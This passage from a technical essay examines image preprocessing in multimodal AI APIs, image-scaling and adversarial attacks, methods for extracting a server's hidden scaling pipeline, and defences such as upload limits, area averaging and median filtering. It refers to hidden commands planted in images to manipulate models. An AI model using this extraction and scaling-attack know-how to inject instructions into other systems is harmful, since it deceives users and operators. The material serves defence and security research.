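| Scaling algorithm and antialiasing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Library and version | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Treatment of transparency | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The undisclosed scaling algorithm is the most serious gap, because a copy with the right dimensions may still differ from the server's version. Anthropic suggests Pillow's resize function to developers who shrink images themselves, but does not say that its own servers use it.

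Providers can improve their documentation quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation gave a limit of "~1,600 tokens" per image, which was too vague for developers to calculate an exact size. The current guide has exact limits and a function that returns the width and height.

OpenAI gives nearly as much detail about sizes, but some of its settings have misleading names, including "high" on its newest models. On GPT-5.4, "low" detail allows 6,144 patches and "high" only 2,500, so a large photograph may reach the model at a higher resolution under "low". The default behaves like "high" on GPT-5.4 but like "original" on GPT-5.5, so a developer who changes only the model's name may send the new model a much larger image.

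Google's guide to resolution gives developers the least information. It lists a default limit of 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4 models, and limits from 280 to 2,240 at other settings. Developers can use these figures to estimate a bill, but not to reproduce the image the model receives. For PDFs, the guide's table adds "Native Text" to the image tokens at three settings but not at the default. "Native Text" presumably means the file's text layer, in which case developers can't tell from the table whether hidden text reaches the model by default.

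Some pages from the same company also contradict each other. In June 2026, Google's *Understand and count tokens* still described 768-pixel tiles of 258 tokens each, next to code examples for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Read literally, that rule would split a 3000 × 2000 image into 12 tiles and count 3,096 tokens, nearly three times the default maximum in the resolution guide. In May, OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* stated that "low" detail resizes an image to 512 by 512 pixels, while the main guide now states that on several models the image fits within a square of that size. A 3000 × 2000 photograph would become a distorted square under the first rule and a 512 × 341 picture under the second. A developer had asked which was right in an earlier forum post, *Gpt-4-vision-preview 'low' detail resizing*. The main guide now answers this, stating that all resizing preserves the image's proportions.

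Developers sometimes discover such problems through their bills. The forum post *Incorrect Image Token Calculation Results in Overcharging* reports 1,032 tokens for a 384 × 128 image that should have counted as 258 under Google's rule. In *Gemini_api_image_url file size and token count is not match*, another user reports the opposite problem, with 258 tokens for every image tested, including one of 3840 × 2160 pixels. These are unverified complaints about older models, but they show that outsiders can partly check a published size rule, because the token count depends on it.

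### Configuration files for open models

Many open-weight models on Hugging Face come with a configuration file called preprocessor_config.json. The file for CLIP, an older OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, lists the sizes, means, standard deviations and scaling method, which is given as the number 3, Pillow's code for bicubic scaling. A developer can therefore learn, without running the model, that the processor scales the image's shorter side to 224 pixels and then crops a 224 × 224 square from the centre. A 3000 × 2000 photograph becomes 336 × 224 pixels, and the crop removes a third of its width.

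The configuration file is incomplete without the code that reads it. A resampling setting of 3 means bicubic scaling in Pillow but area scaling in OpenCV, so someone who rewrites the processor for another library could copy the setting and get a different method. Hugging Face has offered processors based on Pillow and faster ones based on torchvision, and has warned that switching between them causes minor differences in output. The file also doesn't specify the image decoder or the library version. Developers who need an exact match should record the versions of all the software and keep a few processed images for comparison.

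### A 3000 × 2000 image

Suppose a developer wants to send a 3000 × 2000 photograph to a newer Claude model, whose limits are 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. At 28 × 28 pixels per token, Anthropic's rule works as follows:

1. At full size, the image needs 108 × 72 = 7,776 tokens, which is too many.
2. Reducing the width to the 2,576-pixel limit gives 2576 × 1717 pixels. That still needs 92 × 62 = 5,704 tokens.
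3. The largest size that fits is 2352 × 1568, which needs 84 × 56 = 4,704 tokens. At 2353 × 1569, the image would need 85 × 57 = 4,845.

The same photograph has very different sizes on other models. These figures follow from the published rules:

| Model and setting | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2352 × 1568 pixels |
| Older Claude models | 1344 × 896 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3000 × 2000 pixels |
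| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | About 1920 × 1280 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, default | About 1920 × 1280 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, "low" | 2048 × 1365 pixels |
| GPT-5.1, default | 1152 × 768 pixels, covered by six tiles |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | At most 1,120 tokens, pixel size not stated |

Some of the OpenAI figures are approximate because OpenAI's written rule is to adjust the scale until the image fits, and it doesn't specify exactly how. For example, 1920 × 1280 and 1921 × 1280 pixels both fit the "high" limit on GPT-6 Astra. A one-pixel difference would be trivial for an ordinary photograph, but it might make an attack image fail in a test and work on the server. Developers can check the exact size with OpenAI's calculator.

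A developer can avoid most of this uncertainty by resizing the image before upload. For the Claude example, this takes four steps:

1. Turn the photograph upright, blend any transparency with a chosen background and convert the result to RGB.
2. Shrink it to 2352 × 1568 pixels with a known function and antialiasing.
3. Save it as a PNG, which is lossless, and inspect the saved file.
4. Upload that file with the setting "oversized_image": "error".

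With this setting, Anthropic's server rejects the image if it would otherwise have to shrink it. Both sides are already multiples of 28, so the server adds no padding. It may still convert the file's format, but this changes little in a plain RGB image. The image the developer inspected should therefore match the model view before normalisation.

The image may be too large to send as a PNG. It contains about 11 megabytes of pixel data, and Anthropic's limit of 10 megabytes per image applies after the file is converted to text for transmission, which makes it a third larger. The PNG must therefore stay below about 7.5 megabytes, or 3.75 under Amazon Bedrock's lower limit. If a detailed photograph exceeds that, the developer may have to use JPEG and should then inspect the compressed version.

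The method does not cover whole PDFs. Anthropic converts their pages to images on its own servers, at sizes the developer does not control, and the setting does not apply to them. A developer who needs to inspect the pages could convert them to images and send those instead. This would also keep out hidden text like that in Howard's algebra quiz, because the model would receive no separate text layer.

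Inspecting a few sample images also won't protect users who upload their own later. The application can apply the same four steps to every upload, but a person or a program still has to examine the resulting images. Even so, the developer now controls the scaling method and has the exact image to show in a preview.

### Faults without an attacker

Differences in preprocessing also cause ordinary faults, so developers have reason to document it even if attacks are rare. For example, an agent that clicks on a screen can miss its target if its developer assumes the wrong image size. Older Claude models receive a 1920 × 1080 screenshot at 1456 × 819 pixels and return coordinates for the smaller image. Anthropic warns that developers who consider only the limit on the longer side will assume 1568 × 882. If the model locates a button 1,400 pixels from the left, the correct position on the screen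 is 1,846 pixels, but the mistaken assumption gives 1,714, so the agent would click 132 pixels too far to the left.

*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, by Parmar and colleagues, describes a similar problem in research on image generators. Researchers often rate generators with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones, using features that a neural network extracts from resized copies. Libraries that resized without antialiasing distorted those features, so a generator's score could depend on the library. JPEG compression affected the score too. If a generator had learned from compressed pictures, compressing its output could improve its score. Parmar and colleagues published a reference implementation so that others could compare results fairly.

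*SysNoise* examined differences between the software used to train a model and the software used to run it, covering more than 20 models and tasks that included image classification, object detection and language. Small differences in preprocessing, in the model's own calculations and in the handling of its output could add up to a noticeable loss of performance. Training on more varied or adversarial data helped only a little. Both studies describe older software, and some defaults have since improved, but the problem can still occur whenever a developer uses a different library from the one used in training.

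In September 2026, Schild and de Melo tested how strongly vision-language models depend on image size. They took 1,000 image-question pairs from five benchmarks and enlarged the images by factors of 1.5 to 6, without adding information. Several models became more accurate at 1.5 times the original size and less accurate at larger sizes, while others lost accuracy from the first enlargement. In a separate test, they placed the original images on a larger white canvas. Accuracy was consistently lower with the image in the top-left corner than in the centre.

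The study did not compare documented and undocumented pipelines, so it can't show that documentation prevents such errors. It does give developers a reason to test any resizing they add, even if the image still looks right. Schild and de Melo also point out that benchmark results can reflect how a model handles image size instead of how well it reasons, which matters to a developer comparing two services.

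### Legal duties and standards

The EU AI Act requires some information about inputs, but does not mention scaling algorithms or previews. Its strictest documentation duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 13, providers must supply instructions to the organisations that use these systems, including specifications for the input data "when appropriate". A list of accepted formats and sizes might satisfy this, even if it omits what happens to an image after upload.

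Annex IV of the Act requires technical documentation that explains how software components feed into each other and, where appropriate, includes input specifications. An image processor could reasonably be one of those components. However, this documentation is for regulators and the bodies that assess the system, so it may never reach a developer. Article 15 requires suitable measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, but leaves the choice of measures open.

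Providers of general-purpose models have other duties. Annex XII requires them to tell companies that build these models into their own products the format of inputs and, where applicable, their maximum size. The three API providers already publish something close to this, and the annex would not require them to name a scaling algorithm.

EN 304 223, a security standard for AI systems from the European standards body ETSI, developed from a British code of practice. It requires developers to keep a clear record of their system's design and recommends making the documentation available to the organisations that operate the system. It also calls for checks on inputs. An auditor could use these provisions to ask about preprocessing, but the standard does not specifically require developers to document how a system resizes images.

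### Keeping the documentation correct

A provider might object that detailed documentation soon becomes outdated. The conflicting pages from Google and OpenAI suggest that this does happen, and wrong documentation can be worse than none if a developer tests the wrong image and concludes that the system is safe. Many developers will also never read the documentation. Publishing details can make the pipeline harder to change, because once customers rely on an exact size or algorithm, even switching to a faster scaling library may break their software.

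Providers can reduce the first two problems by publishing the preprocessing code and giving each version a number. A model's name could then refer to a fixed version, as it often does for open models. To change the pipeline, the provider would have to release a new version, which customers could test before switching. Few developers would need to read the code, because the provider's software library could run it for them.

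Published code can also differ from what the server does, so developers need a way to test the server. Anthropic's token-counting service partly meets this need by applying the oversized-image setting without running the model. An automated test could submit a 2352 × 1568 image, which a newer Claude model should accept, and a 2353 × 1569 image, which it should reject. If either result changed, the developer would know, without reading the documentation, that the size rule had changed.

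Token counts alone are a weaker test. Every width from 2,325 to 2,352 pixels takes up 84 blocks, so many small changes in width wouldn't affect the count. Developers also can't learn the scaling algorithm or what happens to transparency from token counts or size errors. To check those, they would need an endpoint that returns the processed image, like the one suggested for previews, but none of the three guides describes one.

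With such an endpoint, a developer could send a few test pictures every night and compare the results with stored copies. One picture could repeat the pixel values 0, 255, 255, 0 along each row. Shrinking it by a factor of four gives white with a centred bilinear kernel of width 2 and mid-grey with area scaling. A partly transparent picture would test the background colour, and a photograph with an orientation tag would test rotation. The endpoint, like a preview, would have to run the same code as the live service.

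## Whether hiding the pipeline protects it

An endpoint that returns the processed image would help attackers as well as developers, because an attacker could adjust a manipulated image until the hidden picture came out clearly. A provider might therefore prefer to publish nothing about preprocessing, hoping that attackers who don't know the steps will waste effort on changes that preprocessing removes.

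### What an attacker loses by not knowing

There is good evidence that attackers do worse when they don't know the preprocessing pipeline. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) attacked the image classifier ResNet-18 while seeing only the label it returned. Their programs searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong label. They measured the change by its ℓ2 distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which were scaled from 0 to 1.

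A standard attack needed an average distortion of 3.7 against the classifier alone and 28.5 against the classifier with an ordinary preprocessing step in front of it.

The attack starts from a picture that gets the wrong label and moves it step by step towards the original. To find a good direction, the attacker's program adds small random changes and records which ones alter the label. If the server shrinks a 1024 × 1024 image to 224 × 224 by copying the nearest pixels, it discards about 95 per cent of the image's pixels, so most of each random change never reaches the model. Many different uploads produce the same processed image, so the attacker learns nothing by comparing their labels.

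Rounding also wastes an attacker's queries. If the server keeps only 16 brightness levels per colour, the levels are 17 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a change of 3 usually disappears. In tests with up to 50,000 queries per picture, the distortion stopped falling after about 10,000, and attackers who ignored the preprocessing never did as well as those who took it into account.

The increase to 28.5 is somewhat misleading, however, because it comes from the attack's default settings. After Sitawarin and colleagues tuned them, the distortion was 16.5. The picture was also larger than in the test without preprocessing, so the distortion was spread over about 21 times as many pixels. A distortion of 3.7 in a 224 × 224 picture means a typical change of 2.4 levels out of 255 per colour value. In the 1024 × 1024 picture, 28.5 means 4.1 levels and 16.5 means 2.4. The tuned attack therefore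 altered far more pixels than necessary but changed each one by about as much as before, so a viewer might not notice much difference.

The table gives the average distortion for HopSkipJump, a widely used attack, with the best settings in each case. Without preprocessing, the average distortion was 3.6 in these more detailed results.

| Preprocessing step | Attacker ignores the step | Attacker knows the step |
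|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic, 1024 to 224 pixels | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Rounding to 16 levels per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

An attacker who knows the pipeline can avoid cropping and resizing during the search. The attacker shrinks the picture to the size the model uses and submits that, so the server has nothing left to shrink. Once the attack works on the small picture, the attacker calculates the smallest change to the full-size picture that will make preprocessing produce the small one. An earlier attack in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021), which also takes resizing into account, did nearly as well on nearest-neighbour scaling, with a distortion of 3.9.

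Knowing the preprocessing doesn't always restore an attack's full strength. Real pipelines combine several steps, and Sitawarin and colleagues also tested a resize, a crop and JPEG compression together. The attacker wanted one particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve than any wrong label. Knowing the steps reduced the distortion the attack needed from 283.1 to 153.7, but the same attack needed only 19.1 without preprocessing. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore came from the steps themselves and would persist if the provider published them.

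These experiments concern adversarial examples. An image-scaling attack depends even more on knowing the pipeline, because the attacker designs it for one target size. Secrecy could therefore protect well against these attacks, at least until the attacker finds out the size.

### Finding out which steps a system applies

Preprocessor extraction means working out a system's transformations by sending it inputs and observing its answers. The method used by Sitawarin and colleagues tests one guess at a time:

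1. The attacker finds two almost identical images that get different labels. They differ in a single colour value of a single pixel, by one level out of 255. Finding them takes about 40 queries.
2. The attacker guesses a step, such as bilinear scaling to 224 × 224 pixels. On their own computer, they alter both images in ways that this step would completely erase.
3. The attacker submits the altered images. If the guess is right, the model receives the same two inputs as before and returns the same two labels. If it is wrong, some of the alterations reach the model, and at least one label will probably change.
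4. The attacker repeats the test with new alterations until there is at most a 1 per cent chance of accepting a wrong guess.

The two images are a sensitive detector because they lie so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any change to what the model receives can change the label it gives one of them.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on image classifiers that Hugging Face runs as an online service. They chose the service because most of its models have public preprocessing settings, so they could check their results. For each experiment they picked ten models at random.

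| What the attacker had to identify | Average number of queries | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Any resize to between 200 and 800 pixels, including the scaling method | 632 | 543 |
| Any centre crop | 52 | 1.3 |
| Any JPEG quality from 50 to 100 | 70 | 22.8 |
| A resize from a list of typical ones | 49 | 6.8 |

The typical resizes were seven common sizes with bilinear or bicubic scaling, and knowing the list cut the number of queries by more than 90 per cent. Even the average of 632 queries is small compared with the attack itself, which used 5,000 queries per picture in most experiments. An attacker also has to identify the pipeline only once and can reuse the result for any number of pictures.

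This method can only identify steps the attacker has thought to test, so it might miss an unusual transformation written by the operator. It also needs consistent labels. A vision-language model may word its answer differently each time, which could hide the effect of a one-level change.

A model that describes pictures gives an attacker much more information per query than one that returns only a label. To identify how such systems scaled images, Trail of Bits used pictures of checkerboards, concentric circles, coloured bands and slanted edges. Scaling methods leave different traces in these patterns, such as blurring, false bands or bright outlines along edges. The traces were usually enough to identify both the algorithm and the library's implementation of it, although its post doesn't give the number of images needed for each system.

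Xiao and colleagues' 2019 attacks on cloud services succeeded even though the services' scaling settings were hidden. According to Quiring and colleagues, specially made images can reveal both the scaling algorithm and the target size. For example, if a picture of a sloth becomes a shark at one target size and a boat at another, the service's answer would show which of the two sizes it uses.

An attacker doesn't always need to know which scaling algorithm the pipeline uses. If the upload is exactly five times the target width, centred bilinear and bicubic kernels without antialiasing both copy the middle pixel of each block, so one attack image works against both.

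### How much there is to hide

The 2020 survey by Quiring and colleagues covers five scaling methods in three libraries, or 14 combinations, because TensorFlow had no Lanczos scaling. If a server might use any of ten target sizes, an attacker has 140 options to try, which is about 7 bits of secrecy (2⁷ = 128). By comparison, a common type of cryptographic key has 128 bits, and nobody can try all of its possible values.

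The ten sizes are only an example. Allowing every square size from 200 to 800 pixels would give 14 × 601 = 8,414 options, or about 13 bits. Adding 51 possible JPEG qualities would bring the total to 429,114, or nearly 19 bits. These figures overstate the secrecy because the options aren't equally likely. Many developers never change a library's default, so an attacker would try the defaults first.

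An attacker can also identify the steps one at a time, whereas an attacker guessing the key to a well-designed cipher can't tell when part of the guess is correct. Sitawarin and colleagues describe treating the later steps as part of the model while testing the first one. If their average query counts for single steps carried over to a chain, the counts would add rather than multiply, and finding an arbitrary resize, crop and JPEG quality would take about 632 + 52 + 70 = 754 queries.

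### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument against relying on a secret design dates from 1883, when the linguist Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system should "not demand secrecy" and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". Claude Shannon's shorter version is "The enemy knows the system", as given in Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

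The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that a system's security should depend entirely on a secret key, because enemies eventually obtain the system itself through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it without redesigning the system.

The first half of this reasoning applies well to preprocessing. Extracting the settings is a form of reverse engineering and takes few resources. Accidental disclosure is also likely, since an open model's configuration file or an old forum post may reveal them.

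The second half is harder to apply because an ordinary pipeline has no key. Developers choose the image size and scaling method for quality and speed, so only a few values are sensible. They also can't freely change those values, because the model may perform worse on images prepared differently from its training data.

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a design to remain safe if an enemy learns it, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. A server that shrinks images with nearest-neighbour scaling fails this test whether or not its operator discloses the method. A server that uses area scaling passes for attacks that hide one picture inside another, and its operator could keep the method private without relying on secrecy to stop them.

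A post on the blog Financial Cryptography (2004) objects to the principle as a general rule, arguing that plenty of systems do provide security through obscurity. The objection is fair for systems that only need to delay an attacker or make another target more attractive, but hiding a preprocessing pipeline may delay an attacker by only a few hundred queries.

### Randomness drawn for each input

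A server can also randomize its preprocessing for each input, so that extraction can't reveal the next choice in advance. It might shift the image by a few pixels, vary the size or add faint noise. The operator can publish the whole procedure, including the range of possible choices, and keep only the next draw secret. This fits Kerckhoffs's principle much better than a hidden but fixed resize.

Suppose a server shrinks images by a factor of five by copying one pixel from each 5 × 5 block. Before shrinking, it shifts the image by a random 0 to 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The server is then equally likely to copy any of 25 sets of pixels, so an attack image prepared for one set works 4 per cent of the time.

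An attacker who can make 25 attempts has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.96²⁵) of succeeding at least once. To succeed at least half the time on the first attempt, the attacker would have to prepare for 13 of the 25 sets. That means altering 52 per cent of the source pixels, which would probably make the hidden picture visible at full size.

Adversarial examples are harder to stop this way, because the attacker doesn't have to put a complete second picture into the file. An adaptive attacker with a copy of the model can test a change against many random draws and adjust it until it works for most. Sitawarin and colleagues describe preprocessing defences as largely ineffective against attackers with full access to the model, citing, among others, a study of random transformations.

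Attackers who can only send queries have done worse. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, earlier work found that adding a small amount of random noise impeded all such attacks known at the time. Noise makes the labels inconsistent, so the attacker has to repeat each query. If an image gets one label 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, it takes about 65 repeats to identify the more common label with 95 per cent confidence. The attacker searches near the decision boundary, where the two labels are closer to equally likely, and so needs many more repeats.

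Sitawarin and colleagues took this result as a sign that query attacks may lag behind attacks with full access. A defence that works against current query attacks could therefore fail once somebody designs an attack for noisy answers.

Randomness also inconveniences ordinary users, since the same photograph may get different answers on different days. Developers could still reproduce a faulty answer if the server logged the random choice. Previews would also work if the server showed the user the actual draw and used it for the model. An attacker with an ordinary account could preview their own draws but not the victim's.

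### Hidden offsets in Gmail's file classifier

Google has tested several kinds of secret on Magika, a model that identifies file types. Gmail uses it to help choose a malware scanner for each attachment. Magika's preprocessing keeps only the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file. Google had published the code and parameters of the version Gmail used.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, used this information to disguise files. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes misled Magika 90 per cent of the time without damaging the file. With Google's permission, they sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. They also had to remove its .pdf extension, since Gmail seemed to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner.

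They then looked for something Gmail could keep secret. One option was to change the starting points and lengths of the three slices of the file, while keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. The attacker knew that the server selected three slices but not their exact positions, and trained a single substitute model with different ones. Attacks developed on that model worked much less often against the real one.

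A well-funded attacker could still succeed. Nasr and colleagues trained up to 4,096 substitute models with randomly chosen positions and looked for changes that misled all of them. These changes also misled the target more than 90 per cent of the time. The attacker could reduce the training needed by sending test files with shifted bytes and watching how the system classified them, which is preprocessor extraction applied to files.

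Gmail eventually adopted a secret key. The server uses it to scramble each 16-byte block of a file with one round of AES encryption before the file reaches the model, which is trained to recognise file types from the scrambled data.

| What Gmail's model keeps secret | The attacker's resources | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model itself, 13 bytes changed | 90% |
| The random start of its training | One substitute model, 10 bytes changed | 35% |
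| The positions of the slices | Up to 4,096 substitute models | Above 90% |
| The key for one round of AES | 512 substitute models, 50 bytes changed | 20% |

In every row except the first, the attacker also lacked the model's parameters. The table favours the key somewhat, because the attacker had up to 4,096 substitute models against the hidden positions but only 512 against the key. The key still has a clear advantage in principle, because it allows far more possible preprocessing functions than there are plausible slice positions.

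The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, and Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats allow more than 1,000 free changes near the start of the file. Even random changes misled the protected model when there were enough of them. Training the model on attacked files, a different defence, also failed almost every time an attack altered more bytes than the training had covered.

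The key adds less than a microsecond per file, but it may not suit image models. Nasr and colleagues suspect that scrambling works because file types differ so strongly that a model can still tell them apart afterwards. More rounds of AES reduced Magika's accuracy significantly, and even one round might destroy the finer patterns in a photograph. Scrambling an image after the resize also wouldn't stop an image-scaling attack, because a model trained on scrambled images would still recognise the attacker's hidden picture.

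Either side can cite Magika. Publishing the exact production model made the attack much easier, which supports keeping some details private. But the study also led to a better defence. The researchers released the defence's code, while the key and the parameters of Gmail's new model stayed secret. Some of the researchers worked at Google and might have found the weakness without a public release, so the case doesn't prove that openness was necessary.

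### When secrecy buys time

Rate limits make secrecy more useful. If a service accepts 50 images a day from each account, an attacker with one account would need about 13 days to identify an arbitrary resize, which takes 632 queries on average. A typical resize would take one day. An attacker with ten accounts could identify even the arbitrary resize in less than two days.

The benefit of hiding the pipeline depends on the attack. An adversarial example that needs 5,000 queries already takes 100 days at 50 queries a day, so having to extract the pipeline first adds little delay. An image-scaling attack needs no queries if the pipeline is public, since the attacker can prepare and test the image offline. Hiding the pipeline forces that attacker to query the service first, which gives the operator a chance to notice.

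Some extraction methods are easy to notice. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) criticises an earlier method of copying models through random queries because such queries look nothing like normal inputs. It argues that a service could spot them even if an attacker divided them among many accounts with ten queries each. Checkerboards and concentric circles would look unusual too, although developers might upload them for legitimate tests. A service could also watch for long series of almost identical images. This monitoring would detect fewer attackers if the provider published its pipeline, because attackers would have less reason to experiment.

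Secrecy helps most when the attacker can't query the system and gets only one attempt. A company might run its own model on scanned job applications, for example, and never show applicants the output. An applicant who wanted to hide text in an image would have to guess the target size and scaling method. The odds of guessing right would probably be much better than 1 in 140, because the company may use a library's defaults. The applicant could also hide text for several sizes in one file, or send the same file to many employers and need only one to be vulnerable.

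Frequent changes can make an attacker's knowledge outdated. If an operator switched between several image sizes every day, the attacker would have to repeat the extraction each time, but this takes only about 49 queries for a typical resize. The operator would have to check that the model worked well at every size, and customers who rely on exact coordinates would have to adapt to each change. Rotating the scaling method would be a mistake if some of the methods were unsafe, because the system would be exposed on the days it used them.

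### What secrecy costs defenders

A provider that wants to hide its pipeline can't offer previews of scaled images, because anyone with an account could upload a checkerboard and identify the scaling method from the preview instead of inferring it from the model's answers. Hiding the pipeline therefore rules out the one measure that would have shown the hidden command to the victim of the calendar theft.

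Hiding the pipeline also prevents developers from testing what the model will receive. A developer could extract the settings the way an attacker would, but few have a reason to send hundreds of queries to do so, and monitoring designed to catch attackers might block their accounts. Independent researchers face the same obstacle. Trail of Bits had to build a set of test images before it could show that the products were vulnerable, and a team with less time might have given up.

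Attackers can divide the work more easily, because once one person has identified a service's preprocessing settings, anybody can use them until the provider changes the pipeline.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the target size but not the scaling algorithm. Withholding the algorithm hides very little from attackers. If the server uses one of the 14 combinations in the 2020 survey, an attacker is missing less than 4 bits of information and could prepare an image for each combination and try them all in an afternoon. A developer who wants to reproduce the exact image the model receives has to guess among the same 14.

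## Repairing or checking the pipeline automatically

Previews and documentation depend on a person noticing a problem. A service could instead prevent the presentation view and the model view from differing, or have software compare them on every upload. Either approach, if it works, also protects people who never look at a preview, and agents and batch jobs that nobody watches.

### Making the two views agree

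Trail of Bits recommends that a secure system not downscale images and instead reject uploads whose width or height is too large. The model then receives each accepted image at full size, so content that appears only after downscaling never reaches it.

Limiting the size of uploaded images doesn't reduce the detail the model gets, because the service would have shrunk a larger photograph anyway. But a 4000 × 3000 phone photograph needs more than three times the tokens that newer Claude models accept, so the user or an app has to shrink it before uploading it. A user who does this in a photo editor sees the result, but if an app does it silently, the risky step has only moved from the server to the phone. Trail of Bits doesn't estimate how many uploads a limit would block. Anthropic already lets developers choose to get an error for oversized images, but a consumer chatbot that rejected ordinary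 phone photographs would probably annoy its users.

A looser limit would still help by keeping the scaling ratio β low. If a service accepts images up to twice the target width and height, even a bilinear kernel of width 2 leaves no gaps, although nearest-neighbour scaling would still skip up to three quarters of the pixels.

Models that use tiles may resize an image even when it is within the limit. If an image fills a four-by-three grid of tiles, the software has to shrink it by up to a factor of four to make the thumbnail. The limit would have to cover that step too.

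The other way to make the displayed image match the model's input is to resize the upload once and use that copy for both. The service decodes the upload, turns it upright, blends any transparent areas with a background, resizes the result and saves it losslessly. The chat window then shows this copy in place of the original. If it showed the two side by side, a harmless-looking original could still reassure the user.

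A shared copy also prevents the gain-map attack on moderation, which previews can't expose. If the service publishes only the standard copy that its moderation system checked, nobody else receives the harmful HDR version, but honest photographers would lose their HDR highlights.

Users would also lose resolution. Under the older Claude size limit, the shared copy of the phone photograph would keep about 10 per cent of its pixels and would look poor on a large screen. The service could keep the original for download, but anyone who opened it would again see a different image from the one the model received.

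A shared copy shows a hidden command on the screen, but somebody still has to notice it, and the model can still read it. An upload limit is stronger in this respect because it prevents the command from forming.

### Scaling without gaps

A service that has to shrink images can choose a method that reads every source pixel. Quiring and colleagues describe an ideal algorithm as one that also gives all pixels equal weight. Area averaging does both, but it takes some extra computing time and may produce a blurrier image, which could remove structure that a model needs.

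One test of safer scaling used an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Pillow's wide kernels force an attacker to alter much more of the picture, so the attack was designed to keep the alterations sparse. In each optimisation step, it could change two pixels freely and the others by at most 10 levels out of 255. With 120 image pairs for each method and scaling ratios between 4 and 5, the attack never worked against bilinear scaling and worked once against bicubic, where the image showed obvious traces of the hidden picture.

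Area averaging needed a different attack, because it processes rectangular blocks instead of rows and columns. Quiring and colleagues tried two:

- The attacker spreads a small change over all the pixels in a block until the average reaches the desired value.
- The attacker turns individual pixels fully black or white until the average is right, and leaves the rest alone.

The spread-out and sparse changes both produced the desired small picture every time, but largely overwrote the original. The typical error was about 95 levels per pixel value for the spread-out change and 118 for the sparse one. Choosing a source image that already resembled the target reduced these errors to about 40 and 64 levels, but the target was still visible in every case. This is strong evidence for area averaging as a defence, since the attacker knew the method and could choose the most favourable pictures.

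Trail of Bits nevertheless warns against relying on the least vulnerable algorithm, because attacks are not restricted to the common scaling methods. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues, whose hidden text consists of broad shapes that survive averaging, support the warning. They tried five generic defences on 100 images:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area resampling | 67% |
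| Median reconstruction | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area resampling | 69% |
| Gaussian blur | 67% |
| Random masking, five versions | 68% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The result matters most for applications that shrink images to tiny thumbnails, where a safer kernel is not enough.

### Repairing the altered pixels

Some developers can't change their scaling method, for example because their model performs worse on images resized in another way. Quiring and colleagues designed a selective median filter that repairs the image before an ordinary resize:

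1. From the scaling algorithm and the target size, the filter works out which source pixels the resize will read.
2. Around each of these pixels, it takes a window 2β pixels wide and high.
3. It ignores any other pixels in the window that the resize will read, since the attacker may have altered those too.
4. It replaces the pixel with the median of the remaining ones.

If an attacker turns one pixel black in a 4 × 4 block of light grey pixels with the value 200, area averaging returns 187.5, which leaves a faint trace of the attack. The median of the untouched pixels is 200, which removes the trace completely. In the experiments, traces left by area averaging or Pillow were too weak to produce the attacker's answer, but they sometimes kept the classifier from giving the right one.

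A second filter picks a random pixel from the window instead of calculating the median. It is faster but leaves more noise in the image. The ranges below cover seven combinations of library and scaling method.

| Result with VGG19 | Median filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images that produced the attacker's class | None | None |
| Attack images that regained the original prediction | 99.6% to 100% | 88.1% to 97.7% |
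| Ordinary images with the correct output | 98.9% to 99.6% | 89.1% to 98.0% |

The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio β. Each window contains 100 pixels at β = 5 and 400 at β = 10. Even so, both filters were almost ten times faster than VGG19 on the same processor. The delay would matter more on a small device, or for a program that resizes large image collections without running a model.

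An attacker who knows about the median filter can also alter the surrounding pixels. The attack began to succeed when the attacker could change about 40 per cent of each window, but changing even 20 per cent left clear traces. In a user study, participants recognised most of these attacks.

### When the attack also exploits the model

These tests assumed that the attacker would hide a complete second picture. Gao and colleagues instead hid the slight changes that turn an image into an adversarial example. Their program generates random noise at the model's input size and calculates how to alter the full-size image so that a similar change survives the filter and the resize. It then uses the model's outputs to improve the alteration.

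They tested this on photographs reduced from 672 to 224 pixels with OpenCV's bilinear method. The table shows how often the attack fooled a ResNet-50 classifier within a fixed limit on the size of the change, adjusted for image size.

| Target of the attack | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with 224-pixel images | 33.0% | 53.0% |
| Model with undefended scaling | 74.0% | 90.0% |
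| Model with the median filter | 39.2% | 67.0% |
| Model with the median filter, attack not adjusted for it | 19.0% | 34.0% |

The last row shows why a defence needs testing against an adaptive attacker. After Gao and colleagues adjusted the attack, the filter removed much of the attacker's advantage but not all of it. The unadjusted attack did worse than an attack on the model alone, so that result by itself would suggest that the filter had solved the problem.

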